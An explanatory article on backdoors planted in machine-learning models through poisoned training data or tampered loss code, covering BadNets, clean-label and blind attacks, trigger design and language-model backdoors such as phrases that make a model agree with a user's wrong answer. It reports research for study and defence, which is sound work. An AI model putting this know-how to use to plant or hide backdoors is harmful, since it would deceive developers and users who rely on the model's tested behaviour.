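# Backdoors planted in machine-learning models through poisoned training, and the case of model spinning

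## What is a backdoor in a machine-learning model?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Someone has trained the behaviour into the model or written it in directly, and the model works as users expect on all other inputs. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present. Researchers also call backdoors trojans. In the classic example, given in the documentation of TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, a classifier identifies road signs correctly but labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a sticky note on it. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, because otherwise the backdoor would activate during testing and reveal the attack.

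In an image classifier, the payload is usually a wrong label. In a language model, it can be a fixed sentence, insecure code or a command that the model sends to a computer. It can also be a slant, as in model spinning, where the text favours or disparages a chosen name but still reads like a competent answer.

### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, written together as θ. In supervised learning, the training program works through a dataset of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct output. For each pair, it computes a loss, L(θ(x), y), which is small when the model's output, θ(x), is close to y and large when it is far from y. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the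 developers measure the model's accuracy on examples kept out of training.

The loss depends only on the pairs in the dataset. If an attacker adds pairs that link a trigger to a wrong output, training lowers the loss on those pairs just as it does on the developer's. The developer never writes down the rule the model learns. That rule is spread across the weights, which nobody can read like source code.

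Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pretraining adjusts the weights θ of a model such as GPT to raise the sum of log P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋ₖ, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ), the log-probability of each token given the k tokens before it, over a huge body of unlabelled text. At each position, the model produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts the pretrained model to a task such as summarising or following instructions.

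Pretraining a language model takes a lot of computation. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) estimates around 500,000 training steps over gigabytes or terabytes of text for models of that time. Most people therefore start from a model someone else has pretrained, and they inherit whatever is in it.

The effects a backdoor can have depend heavily on whether the model is a classifier or a text generator. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, and normally one of them is right. If the backdoor changes a correct label, the new label is an error that anyone can detect by comparing it with the truth. A generator returns a whole sequence of tokens, and often many sequences are acceptable, as with summaries of a news article. The payload therefore need not be a mistake, although attacks on text generators before 2021 did not exploit this and forced a predetermined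 string into the output. Some tasks that produce sequences, such as labelling each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, have a single correct answer, so changing it still produces an error.

### Two tasks in one model

The usual formal definition treats a backdoored model θ as one that has learned two tasks. The main task t: X → Y maps ordinary inputs to ordinary outputs. The backdoor task t*: X* → Y* maps inputs that contain the trigger to outputs that the attacker chose. So θ(x) = y for a normal input x, and θ(x*) = y* for a triggered input x*. An earlier version, in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), adds a test Bd(x) that equals 1 if the input has the trigger and 0 if it does not. The model behaves as though it ran this test to choose between the tasks, but no line of code performs the test, because training encoded the condition in the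 model's weights.

In ordinary multi-task learning, each task has its own output layer. In a backdoored model, the main task and the backdoor task share one, so the backdoor outputs Y* must be a subset of the main task's outputs Y. For example, a sign classifier can only output one of its sign labels, so the attacker must choose among those. Within that limit, the backdoor task can be complex. One model in the 2020 paper counted the faces in a photograph, but identified particular people instead when the trigger was present.

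With a classifier, the two tasks also contradict each other wherever the trigger appears. This doesn't matter to the attacker if the trigger is a strange pattern that no normal input contains. But a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a name in a film review, has to be uncommon. If half of all reviews mentioned the name, a model that called all of those reviews positive would be visibly bad at judging reviews.

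Planting a backdoor and setting it off are separate events, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) calls injection and activation. They may happen months apart and involve different people. When the trigger is a name, an ordinary user who types that name activates the backdoor without knowing it exists.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. The survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, expresses both as risks. Let C(x) be the label that the model assigns to x, let x′ be the same input with the trigger added, and let S(y) be the label that the attacker wants for an input whose true label is y. Then:

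- the standard risk is the probability that C(x) ≠ y, and clean accuracy is one minus this;
- the backdoor risk is the probability that C(x′) ≠ S(y), and the ASR is one minus this.

An attacker wants both risks to be low. The survey adds a third risk, that a person or program notices the poisoned examples. This risk tends to fall as the attacker lowers the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data they have altered.

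The attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading if it includes inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class. For example, a perfect classifier with no backdoor, tested on equal numbers of road signs from ten classes, would have an ASR of 10% for the target label "speed limit", because a tenth of the signs are speed limit signs. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) avoids this by counting only triggered inputs from the other classes, and it reports accuracy on clean inputs from the target class separately.

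A backdoored model's clean accuracy depends on which clean data the tester uses, so a victim who tests on only one collection may see little wrong. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, fine-tuned speech-recognition models to output a fixed phrase whenever one particular person spoke. Whisper-medium, a transcription model from OpenAI, output the phrase on 90.2% of that person's recordings and on 1.7% of other people's. Its word error rate rose only from 3.46% to 4.15% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings that the researchers had also used in training. On FLEURS, which they had not used in training, the error rate roughly doubled, from 6.69% to 13.24%.

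Both measures require someone to specify what the payload looks like, which is easy when it is a label or a fixed phrase. When the payload is a slant in otherwise acceptable text, there is no fixed output to match, so researchers have to use a second model, such as a sentiment classifier, to detect it.

### Attacks that resemble backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters after training has finished, often by an amount too small to notice, so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. The attacker looks for a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker adds one. The two attacks can have identical effects. Some adversarial patches push an unmodified classifier towards the attacker's label on almost any image, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conceded in 2020 that a backdoor with a pixel-pattern trigger does the same thing but is harder to carry out, since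 the attacker must first tamper with the model.

The attacker chooses both the trigger and the payload. The trigger can be a single pixel, the payload can be a completely different task, and in some cases nobody has to tamper with the input. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the test data. That is true if someone has to add the trigger to the input, as with a sticker on a sign, but not if the trigger already occurs in ordinary inputs.

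In practice, backdoors are hard to tell apart from other flaws by observing a model's behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes false alarms as a major problem throughout the programme. If a patch on an image causes a strong misclassification, the model may have a backdoor, the patch may be an adversarial example, or the model may just be badly trained. The team that built the test models tried to reduce this confusion by making them accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but the problem persisted. Models also learn accidental shortcuts from their data, such as an association between cows and grass, and an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones. Whether something counts as a backdoor therefore depends partly on how it got there, which may not be clear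 from the model's behaviour.

Data poisoning includes attacks other than backdoors. Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers created training examples of spam full of words from legitimate email, so that the filter began to block real messages. Developers can usually spot this kind of damage because the standard accuracy figures drop. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few specific inputs that the attacker picked in advance. A backdoor is more flexible because it should work on any input with the trigger added, including inputs that did not exist when the attacker prepared the poisoned data.

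An ordinary software backdoor is code. Attackers have uploaded model files that run malicious code on the user's machine, and someone who inspects the code can find this kind of attack. Reese and colleagues distinguish these attacks from trojans because they involve no hidden trigger in the model's behaviour. A backdoor in a model's weights can exist without any malicious code in the software that runs the model, so a scan for such code would not detect it.

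### Who can plant a backdoor, and what the victim can check

The weakest attacker controls only some of the training data. The victim still controls the full dataset, the training procedure and the finished model, and can in principle inspect all of them, but datasets can run to a billion items, too many to check by hand. Some attackers cannot even choose the labels on their own examples. For example, in malware detection anyone can submit a file, but antivirus software decides its label.

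Other attackers control the training process. A cloud platform that trains a model for a customer can secretly change the data or the training schedule. Li and colleagues assume that it cannot change the model's architecture, because the customer would notice. The customer gets the weights back and can test them or fine-tune them on a small set of trusted data. In the attack that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied in 2020, the attacker controls only the code that computes the loss, and never sees the data or the resulting model. The victim could catch this attack by reading the code. Automated tests would not have helped much, because those in the popular repositories the two researchers examined checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

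An attacker who offers a finished model for download is in the strongest position. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an attacker who trains and publishes a model that users adopt because of its benchmark scores, which gives the attacker a strong reason to make it perform well. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) lists high general performance among the attacker's goals, along with a backdoor that survives attempts at removal or at least cannot be removed without a large loss of performance. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the attacker need not have trained the model and only has to be able to overwrite its weight file, which a malicious maintainer or someone with a stolen publishing account could do.

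Machine-learning practitioners often rely on other people's models. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey in which 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned third-party models and 24.3% used none.

These users rarely have the training data, which limits how much they can check. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and that they don't know what the trigger might be. This seems too pessimistic for people who have downloaded the weights, since they can analyse the file or train the model further, even if few do. The assumption fits customers of a hosted service much better, since they cannot inspect or alter the model, though they can still filter its inputs.

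These positions are roughly nested. An attacker who controls all of training can also poison the data, so an attack that works for the weakest attacker is also available to stronger ones. A defence that needs only the finished model can also be used by a victim who has the training data.

### Early history

Poisoning predates backdoors in neural networks. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Geigel (2013) seems to have made the first neural-network trojan, by training a network on a compromised dataset with modified code and encoding a malicious program in its weights. A specific input caused the system to interpret the encoded data as a payload. This was close to conventional malware hidden in a network. Geigel (2014), in *Unsupervised Learning Trojan*, extended the idea to algorithms that learn without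 labels and to attackers who control much less of the environment.

Krčo and colleagues credit Geigel with coming first, while NIST calls BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, the first backdoor poisoning attack. The two claims are compatible because BadNets relied only on poisoned data and needed no modified code. The later literature grew from BadNets, from a 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues, and from *Trojaning attack on neural networks* (2018) by Liu, Ma and colleagues.

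## How does training plant a backdoor in a classifier?

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in a classifier is to add mislabelled examples to its training data. The attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them with the class they want the model to output, and trains the model as usual. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* in 2017, and Gu, Liu and colleagues published a longer version in 2019.

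In the main scenario, the attacker is a company that trains a network for a user. The user chooses the architecture (the number and arrangement of the layers) and accepts the network only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. The attacker therefore has to reach that threshold on images it has never seen.

Training on poisoned data finds weights that make the network classify images as usual but change its answer when the trigger is present. The attacker could easily get the same behaviour by adding one part to look for the trigger and a final layer to replace the classifier's answer. But the user would notice the extra layers, so the attacker has to keep the original architecture and change only its weights.

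### The digit experiments

Gu and colleagues started with MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which their network was 99.5% accurate when trained on clean data. They used two triggers in the bottom right corner of the image, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They checked that this corner was dark in all the normal images, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor.

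In one set of attacks, the trigger made the network classify one particular digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5. The researchers tried all 90 pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The error rate on clean images was between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the network trained only on clean data, and the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.91% for every pair.

They also trained a network to answer with the next digit up whenever the trigger was present. This is more complicated because the wrong answer depends on the digit, which the network still has to recognise. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than that of the network trained without a backdoor, and it gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of triggered images.

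The attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training data, the smallest share that Gu and colleagues report for the digits. With larger shares, the network gave the attacker's chosen label to more of the triggered images but also misclassified more of the clean ones.

### The street-sign experiments

The researchers then attacked a system that finds US traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The dataset had 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers relabelled stop signs that carried a trigger as speed-limit signs.

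| Network | Average clean accuracy | Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues reported that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. This is true for the yellow square and flower triggers, but with the bomb trigger, average clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop on speed-limit signs.

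The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger can work on a physical object, but it is only one photograph.

In another version, the trigger caused a random wrong label, and accuracy on triggered signs was 1.3%. The network without a backdoor scored 90.0% on signs without the sticker and 82.0% on signs with it, so the sticker alone lowers accuracy a little, but the backdoor causes nearly all of the drop to 1.3%.

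The last experiment tested whether the backdoor survives when someone retrains the network for a different task. A user downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which have five categories instead of three. They keep the early, convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and textures, and retrain the later layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The new network doesn't have the old target label, so Gu and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when the trigger was present.

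The backdoor carried over to the Swedish network in a weaker form. The Swedish network made from the backdoored one was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on triggered signs. The one made from a network without a backdoor was 72.7% accurate on clean signs and 70.2% accurate on triggered signs.

The attackers could strengthen the backdoor before publishing the US network. They had found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, and they multiplied the incoming weights of these neurons. When they multiplied the weights by 20, the Swedish network scored 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. The summary of *BadNets* gives an average drop of 25%, which seems to come from this strengthened version, since 45.1% is about 25 points below the honest network's 70.2% on triggered signs. Without the strengthening, the drop is about 9 points by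 the same measure.

The backdoor survives retraining on clean images, plausibly because the user leaves the layers containing the trigger neurons unchanged. These neurons are inactive on clean Swedish signs, so training would barely adjust the new connections that lead out of them, and those connections would stay close to their random starting values. When the trigger appears, the neurons would become active and add noise to the result. This would also explain why the Swedish network's mistakes are scattered across labels.

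This attack works only if someone downloads the backdoored network. Gu and colleagues found that 20 of 27 model pages in the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection of pretrained models, listed no checksum, a short code that lets users check that a file hasn't been altered. Keras, a widely used software library, did list checksums, but a bug stopped it from comparing them with the downloaded files.

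### Why poisoned training works

The basic reason is that the trigger is the easiest way for the model to get the poisoned examples right. A simplified network shows how this happens. Suppose that one neuron near the end of the network has an activation a of 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The network's score for the attacker's target label t is then

z = s(x) + w·a

where s(x) is the contribution of everything else in the image and w is the strength of the connection from the trigger neuron to the target label. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the label in the dataset. In a poisoned example that label is t, and the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

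∂L/∂w = (p − 1)·a

For a poisoned image, the gradient is negative whenever p is less than 1. Training moves weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, so every poisoned image increases w. On clean images a is 0, so the gradient is 0 and they don't reduce w.

A stop sign labelled "speed limit" strengthens the connection between an octagonal shape and the speed-limit label, but the far more numerous clean stop signs weaken it. The trigger is the only feature that always appears with the wrong label, so the model ends up relying on it.

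A real network does not start with a trigger neuron, so training has to create one by adjusting the earlier layers in the same way. Gu and colleagues found signs of this. In their digit network, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in their sign network, perhaps because signs appear at many sizes and angles, but the three groups of trigger neurons were in its last convolutional layer.

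The "natural trojans" that Reese and colleagues describe arise in the same way, because the training program fits the model to useful patterns in the data whether they occur by accident or an attacker planted them.

A small number of poisoned images can have a large effect. Suppose a company has 10,000 training images of road signs, 1,000 for each of ten classes. An attacker adds 100 images of other signs with a sticker on them, all labelled "speed limit", so the poisoning rate is about 1%.

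Suppose a model ignores the sticker. Its average loss on clean images is 0.15, and it gives the label "speed limit" a probability of only 1% on each poisoned image, for a loss of −log 0.01, or about 4.6. The poisoned images contribute about 460 to a total loss of about 1,960. They are 1% of the data but almost a quarter of the loss, so training can reduce the loss a lot by getting the model to label them "speed limit".

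Now suppose the model learns to associate the sticker with "speed limit" and gives that label a probability of 98% on the poisoned images. Their total loss falls from 460 to about 2. Even if the average loss on clean images rises slightly, to 0.151, the total loss on all images is about 1,512. Training therefore favours the backdoored model. The model could also lower the loss by memorising the 100 poisoned images, but that takes many separate changes, while learning the sticker lowers the loss on all of them at once.

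The company tests the model on 2,000 clean images. A model without the backdoor gets 1,900 right, and the backdoored model gets 1,892 right, so clean accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.6%. The attacker puts the sticker on the 1,800 test images that don't show speed-limit signs, and the backdoored model labels 1,746 of them as speed limits, an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%.

The company's test misses the backdoor because none of its images has the sticker. When a is 0, the term w·a disappears from the score, however large w has become, so adding more clean images to the test would not help. A backdoored model can even score higher on a test than the original model. Liu and colleagues included a public benchmark's own data when they retrained VGG16, an image classifier, with a backdoor. Its accuracy on that benchmark rose by 2.7 points, and the ASR was at least 99%.

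Real attacks can use even lower poisoning rates than this example. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images of animals and vehicles. They found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the data. This result doesn't establish how many poisoned examples a large language model would need.

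### Poisoning a model the attacker never sees

In BadNets, the attacker runs the training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker can plant a backdoor without any access to the model or the rest of the training data. In their example, an employee adds a few photographs to the training data for a company's face-recognition system so that the system will mistake him or her for a colleague with access to more rooms.

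A face-recognition experiment used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the attack that needed the fewest poisoned images, the trigger was one particular photograph. The attacker added five slightly noisy copies of it to the training data, labelled with the target's name. In ten repetitions, the system always identified the photograph, and new noisy copies of it, as the target. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. The test images for the attack were almost identical to the five poisoned ones, so the model could reach 100% success by recognising one photograph, without learning a trigger that works on anyone.

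A trigger that works on anyone needs more examples. With a picture of purple sunglasses pasted onto faces, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of around 90%. Other glasses did not set off the backdoor. Those 57 images are a tiny share of the 600,000 in the dataset, but the dataset has only about 470 images per person on average, so they would be roughly a tenth of the images labeled with the target's name.

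The attacker can also use a faint trigger in the training data and a stronger one at test time. Chen and colleagues blended a pattern k into a face x using the formula α·k + (1 − α)·x, where α sets how visible the pattern is. They added 115 images to the training data with a random-noise pattern at α = 0.2, which is hard to notice. The attack success rate was 54% when they kept α at 0.2 for the test images and 97% when they raised it to 0.5.

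Real glasses were less reliable than pasted ones. The researchers photographed five volunteers wearing them, each from five angles. With sunglasses, the attack worked on every photograph of two volunteers after 40 poisoned images. For the other three, it still failed on some photographs after 200 poisoned images.

The researchers also attacked VGG-Face, a network whose first 37 layers had been pretrained on clean data and frozen, so the poisoned images affected only the last layer. Some triggers became much harder to plant. A faint Hello Kitty picture needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach an ASR of 93%, while the random-noise pattern reached almost 100% with 11. This is probably because the frozen layers cannot learn to detect the trigger, so the attack depends on whether their existing neurons happen to respond to it.

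### Backdoors without the original training data

If an attacker downloads a finished model and, lacking the original training data, trains it further on new images with a trigger, the backdoor may not work on the people or objects the model originally learned to recognise. When Liu and colleagues tried this with a face recogniser, the trigger worked on 99% of the new faces but on only 36% of images from the original dataset, because the small changes to the weights were not enough to override the model's original training.

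Their 2018 attack solves this by choosing a trigger that suits the model. It has three steps:

1. The attacker picks a neuron inside the network that has strong connections to the layer before it. They choose a shape and position for the trigger, and a program adjusts the pixels inside that shape until the neuron is highly active.
2. The attacker makes substitute training data. For each label, a program starts with an average face and changes it until the network gives that label with high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like the real person, but it works as a training example.
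3. The attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron. Each substitute image appears once with its own label, and once with the trigger and the target label.

The retraining strengthens the path from the chosen neuron to the target label and weakens other paths to that label, so that the model doesn't assign it to normal images. In BadNets, training has to build a detector for whatever trigger the attacker picked, whereas here the attacker finds a neuron that can already act as a detector and designs the trigger around it.

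The attack's success depends on which neuron the trigger is designed to activate. In one comparison on the face recogniser, the ASR on the original dataset was 91.6% with the neuron that the method selected and 47.4% with a random neuron, which the generated trigger did not activate at all. In another comparison, a trigger designed to activate the target label directly, instead of an inner neuron, had an ASR of 18.7%.

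Liu and colleagues attacked five models. Four were classifiers, which handled faces, speech, age and the sentiment of sentences. Their accuracy on normal data fell by 0.2 to 3.5 points, and the attack success rate on the original datasets was between 90.8% and 100%. The fifth model steered a car in a simulator. When a particular billboard was in view, its steering error rose from 0.018 to 0.393 and the car drove off the road.

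The whole attack ran on a laptop. The researchers wrote that it takes less than a day even for a very complex model, but the times they list for the face recogniser add up to about 87 hours, nearly all spent making the substitute images. That is still much less than the weeks or months they say the original training usually takes.

### Backdoors with correct labels

The wrong labels in a BadNets dataset can reveal the attack. Turner and colleagues put 100 poisoned images into a dataset of 50,000 and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images. The 300 images in the large dataset on which this classifier had the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, and anyone looking at those could see that their labels were wrong.

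An attacker might try to avoid this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, such as real photographs of birds labeled "bird". Turner and colleagues found that this barely works. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate was above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

This follows from the gradient above, (p − 1)·a. If the model already recognizes the picture as a bird, p is close to 1, so the gradient is close to 0 and training barely strengthens the connection from the trigger.

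The researchers' solution was to make the poisoned images harder to recognise, though not so hard that a person would question the label. They did this in two ways. One used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other used adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the pixels that raise the loss of a separate classifier as much as possible within a fixed limit:

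x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(θ(x′), y), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change. The attacker then adds the trigger. Because the bird is hard to identify from its shape and colour, the model relies on the trigger instead.

With adversarial perturbations, 75 poisoned images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes, and test accuracy did not noticeably change. Without perturbations, the correct-label attack had no effect with fewer than 300 images. So clean-label attacks are possible, but they need more poisoned images than the ordinary BadNets attack, which was very effective with 75. *HaS-Nets*, a 2020 paper about a defence, also tested the version that uses a generative model and concluded that it is weaker than attacks with wrong labels.

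Turner and colleagues also checked whether the model was using the trigger. During training, they measured the loss on 300 poisoned images of cars, with and without the trigger. The loss with the trigger was as low as on clean images or lower, but the loss without it stayed high throughout, so the model had not learned to recognise those cars by their appearance. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the researchers had deliberately made these images hard to recognise, so a model may rely less on the trigger in an ordinary BadNets attack.

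An extreme case supports the same explanation. When every training image in the target class was poisoned, the model misclassified every clean test image from that class because it had learned to identify the class only by the trigger.

### Backdoors without poisoned data

A company that collects and checks all of its own data can still end up with a backdoored model if someone has tampered with its training code. In the blind attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the altered loss code makes temporary copies of each batch of images, adds the trigger and the attacker's labels, and computes a second loss on them. It then returns a combination of the two:

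ℓ = α₀·ℓ_main + α₁·ℓ_backdoor

The rest of the program treats this as the normal loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The stored dataset never contains a poisoned example.

α₀ and α₁ are hard to choose. If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its main task. An attacker who runs the training can try different values, but a blind attacker cannot see the results. The right values also depend on the data and the model, and can change during training.

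Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used an existing method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm, which recalculates the values as training goes on. It computes the gradient of each loss and finds the values that minimise

‖α₀·∇ℓ_main + α₁·∇ℓ_backdoor‖², with α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither value negative

The minimum gives a direction that reduces both losses, if one exists. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (3, 0) for the main task and (0, 1) for the backdoor. The expression becomes 9α₀² + (1 − α₀)², which is smallest when α₀ = 0.1 and α₁ = 0.9. The combined gradient is then (0.3, 0.9), and a small step against it reduces both losses by the same amount. If α₀ and α₁ were both 0.5, the combined gradient would be (1.5, 0.5), and the main loss would fall nine times as fast as the backdoor loss. The method therefore keeps the task with the larger gradient from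 dominating the update.

The researchers tested this on a network that reads two-digit numbers. One trigger made it add the digits and another made it multiply them, so 73 became 10 or 21. With automatic balancing, accuracy was 96.0% on the main task and about 95% on each backdoor task. With equal fixed values, it was 94.5% on the main task and 93% to 94% on the backdoor tasks. The gain is modest, but a blind attacker can't know in advance that equal values would work this well.

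They also put backdoors into models for ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Changing a single pixel in each image made one model label 99% of them "hen", while its accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%.

Another model classified film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor made it call a review positive if it mentioned the director Ed Wood. The model called 98% of the Ed Wood reviews positive, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was still 91%. A model without the backdoor called 53% of the Ed Wood reviews positive, presumably because many of them were, so the backdoor changed the answer on about 45% of them.

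The attack's extra calculations leave traces because they slow training and use more memory. The attacker can reduce these effects by running the attack code only near the end of training or on a tenth of the batches. A user would notice the slowdown only if they knew how long training normally takes.

### The backdoored answer is wrong

All of these attacks make the model give a wrong answer when the trigger is present. The model labels the stop sign as a speed-limit sign, identifies the employee as their colleague, or rates a scathing review that mentions Ed Wood as positive. The face-counting model that secretly identifies people also gives a wrong answer, because the number it outputs is a code for a person and usually differs from the number of faces in the photograph.

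## What can serve as a trigger, and who has to supply it?

The backdoor in a sign classifier activates only when someone puts a sticker on a stop sign. An attacker who has to add the trigger at the moment of use can affect only inputs they can reach, such as a sign on a public road or a message they send themselves. The film-review backdoor doesn't require this step, because people already mention Ed Wood in their reviews. When a trigger occurs in ordinary inputs, the backdoor can harm people the attacker never comes into contact with.

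Some features could belong to either group. An employee might put on purple sunglasses to fool a face-recognition system, but a stranger might wear the same kind because it is sunny.

### Triggers the attacker adds to an image

The simplest trigger is a patch that covers part of the image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a pattern of nine pixels to make an ImageNet model label photographs "hen". The attack success rate was 99%, and the model's accuracy on clean images did not change. Patches are reliable, but a person may notice them. They also have to stand out from the rest of the image, so white pixels don't work in photographs of the Arctic.

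A blended pattern, such as the random noise that Chen and colleagues used, is harder to see because it covers the whole image faintly, but it becomes less reliable as it gets fainter. Reese and colleagues describe an almost invisible version that alters only the low-frequency part of an image, the gradual shifts in brightness and colour across it. The TrojAI team also used colour filters, such as a sepia tone. People can see a filter, but it looks like an ordinary photo effect, and defences that search for a small suspicious region miss it because it covers the whole image.

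A trigger can be a slight warp of the image, which moves existing pixels without adding a pattern. A small warp is hard to notice without the original image to compare it with. But the attacker has to warp the image file before it reaches the model, which is difficult if the image comes straight from a camera on someone else's car.

Physical objects avoid this problem. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a toy Android robot as a trigger. Their training code drew green and yellow rectangles to represent the toy. They then tested the model on photographs of the real toy in a zoo and reported an ASR of 99%. Bystanders can see a toy, but it doesn't look like an attack. But the attacker can't control the distance, angle and lighting, which is probably why real sunglasses were less reliable than pasted ones in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

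### Triggers the attacker adds to text

The text equivalent of a patch is a fixed phrase. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the attacker adds "Quartz ledger:" to some training questions in which the user suggests an answer, and trains the model to agree with the suggestion. The model then corrects a user who thinks that the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees if the prompt includes the phrase. A tester would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless backdoor in which a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Users are unlikely to type either phrase by accident, but both look odd to anyone who reads the prompt.

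Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, compared several kinds of text trigger on four language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They poisoned about 1% of the training data. The payload was a fixed sentence in reply to an instruction in one task, and the label "sports" for a news article in the other. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the four models.

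| Trigger | Example | ASR, instructions | ASR, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | "mn" at a random place | 0–1% | 59–98% |
| Fixed phrase | "Current year: 2024" at the start | 99% | 100% |
| Sentence structure | A subordinate clause, a comma, then a main clause | 97–99% | 99–100% |
| Combination | "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the text that goes with it | 86–92% | 56–98% |
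| Emotional tone | An angry version of the request | 99–100% | 98–100% |

The rare token almost never produced the attacker's sentence. The failure may be specific to that token and those training settings, since the fixed phrase worked nearly every time. Rare tokens are also easy to spot because they make no sense in context.

The TrojAI team found a similar trade-off between precision and visibility. Common phrases attract less attention than random words, but users sometimes type them and set off the backdoor by accident, which rarely happens with random words. The model's output can also reveal the trigger. When the team used "mercury laboratory thermometer" as a trigger, the model always completed the phrase after the word "mercury", because those words appeared together so often in the poisoned examples.

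A trigger based on sentence structure has no fixed words for a filter to look for, but the attacker has to reword each message to fit the structure. In one example, a request to rewrite the sentence "I enjoy skiing every winter" became "If you rewrite the sentence, we enjoy skiing every winter," which activated the backdoor but no longer made sense as a request.

A combination trigger is a set of ordinary words that activates the backdoor only when all of them appear. It was less reliable than the fixed phrase, and it is easier to detect than it seems, because even common words look out of place when inserted at random. Liu and colleagues tried a filter that deletes words that make a sentence less fluent, and on one model it reduced the attack success rate for news articles from 97% to 26%.

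### Semantic triggers

A semantic trigger already occurs in some ordinary inputs, so the attacker does not have to change them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define this using a test Bd(x), which equals 1 when the input x has the trigger. Let X be the set of inputs the model receives in normal use. With a semantic trigger, Bd(x) = 1 for some inputs in X. With an inserted trigger, the attacker applies a transformation μ to an input x, and the result μ(x) lies outside X.

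The attacker may still edit the training data. The film-review attack replaced a random part of each copied review with "Ed Wood" and labelled the result positive. But the trained model also responded to the name in reviews that nobody had edited. It rated one review as positive even though the reviewer complained that "even ed wood could have done a better job than this".

Images can contain semantic triggers too, such as a car in a rare colour or a person wearing glasses. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker takes photographs that already contain the feature and changes only their labels.

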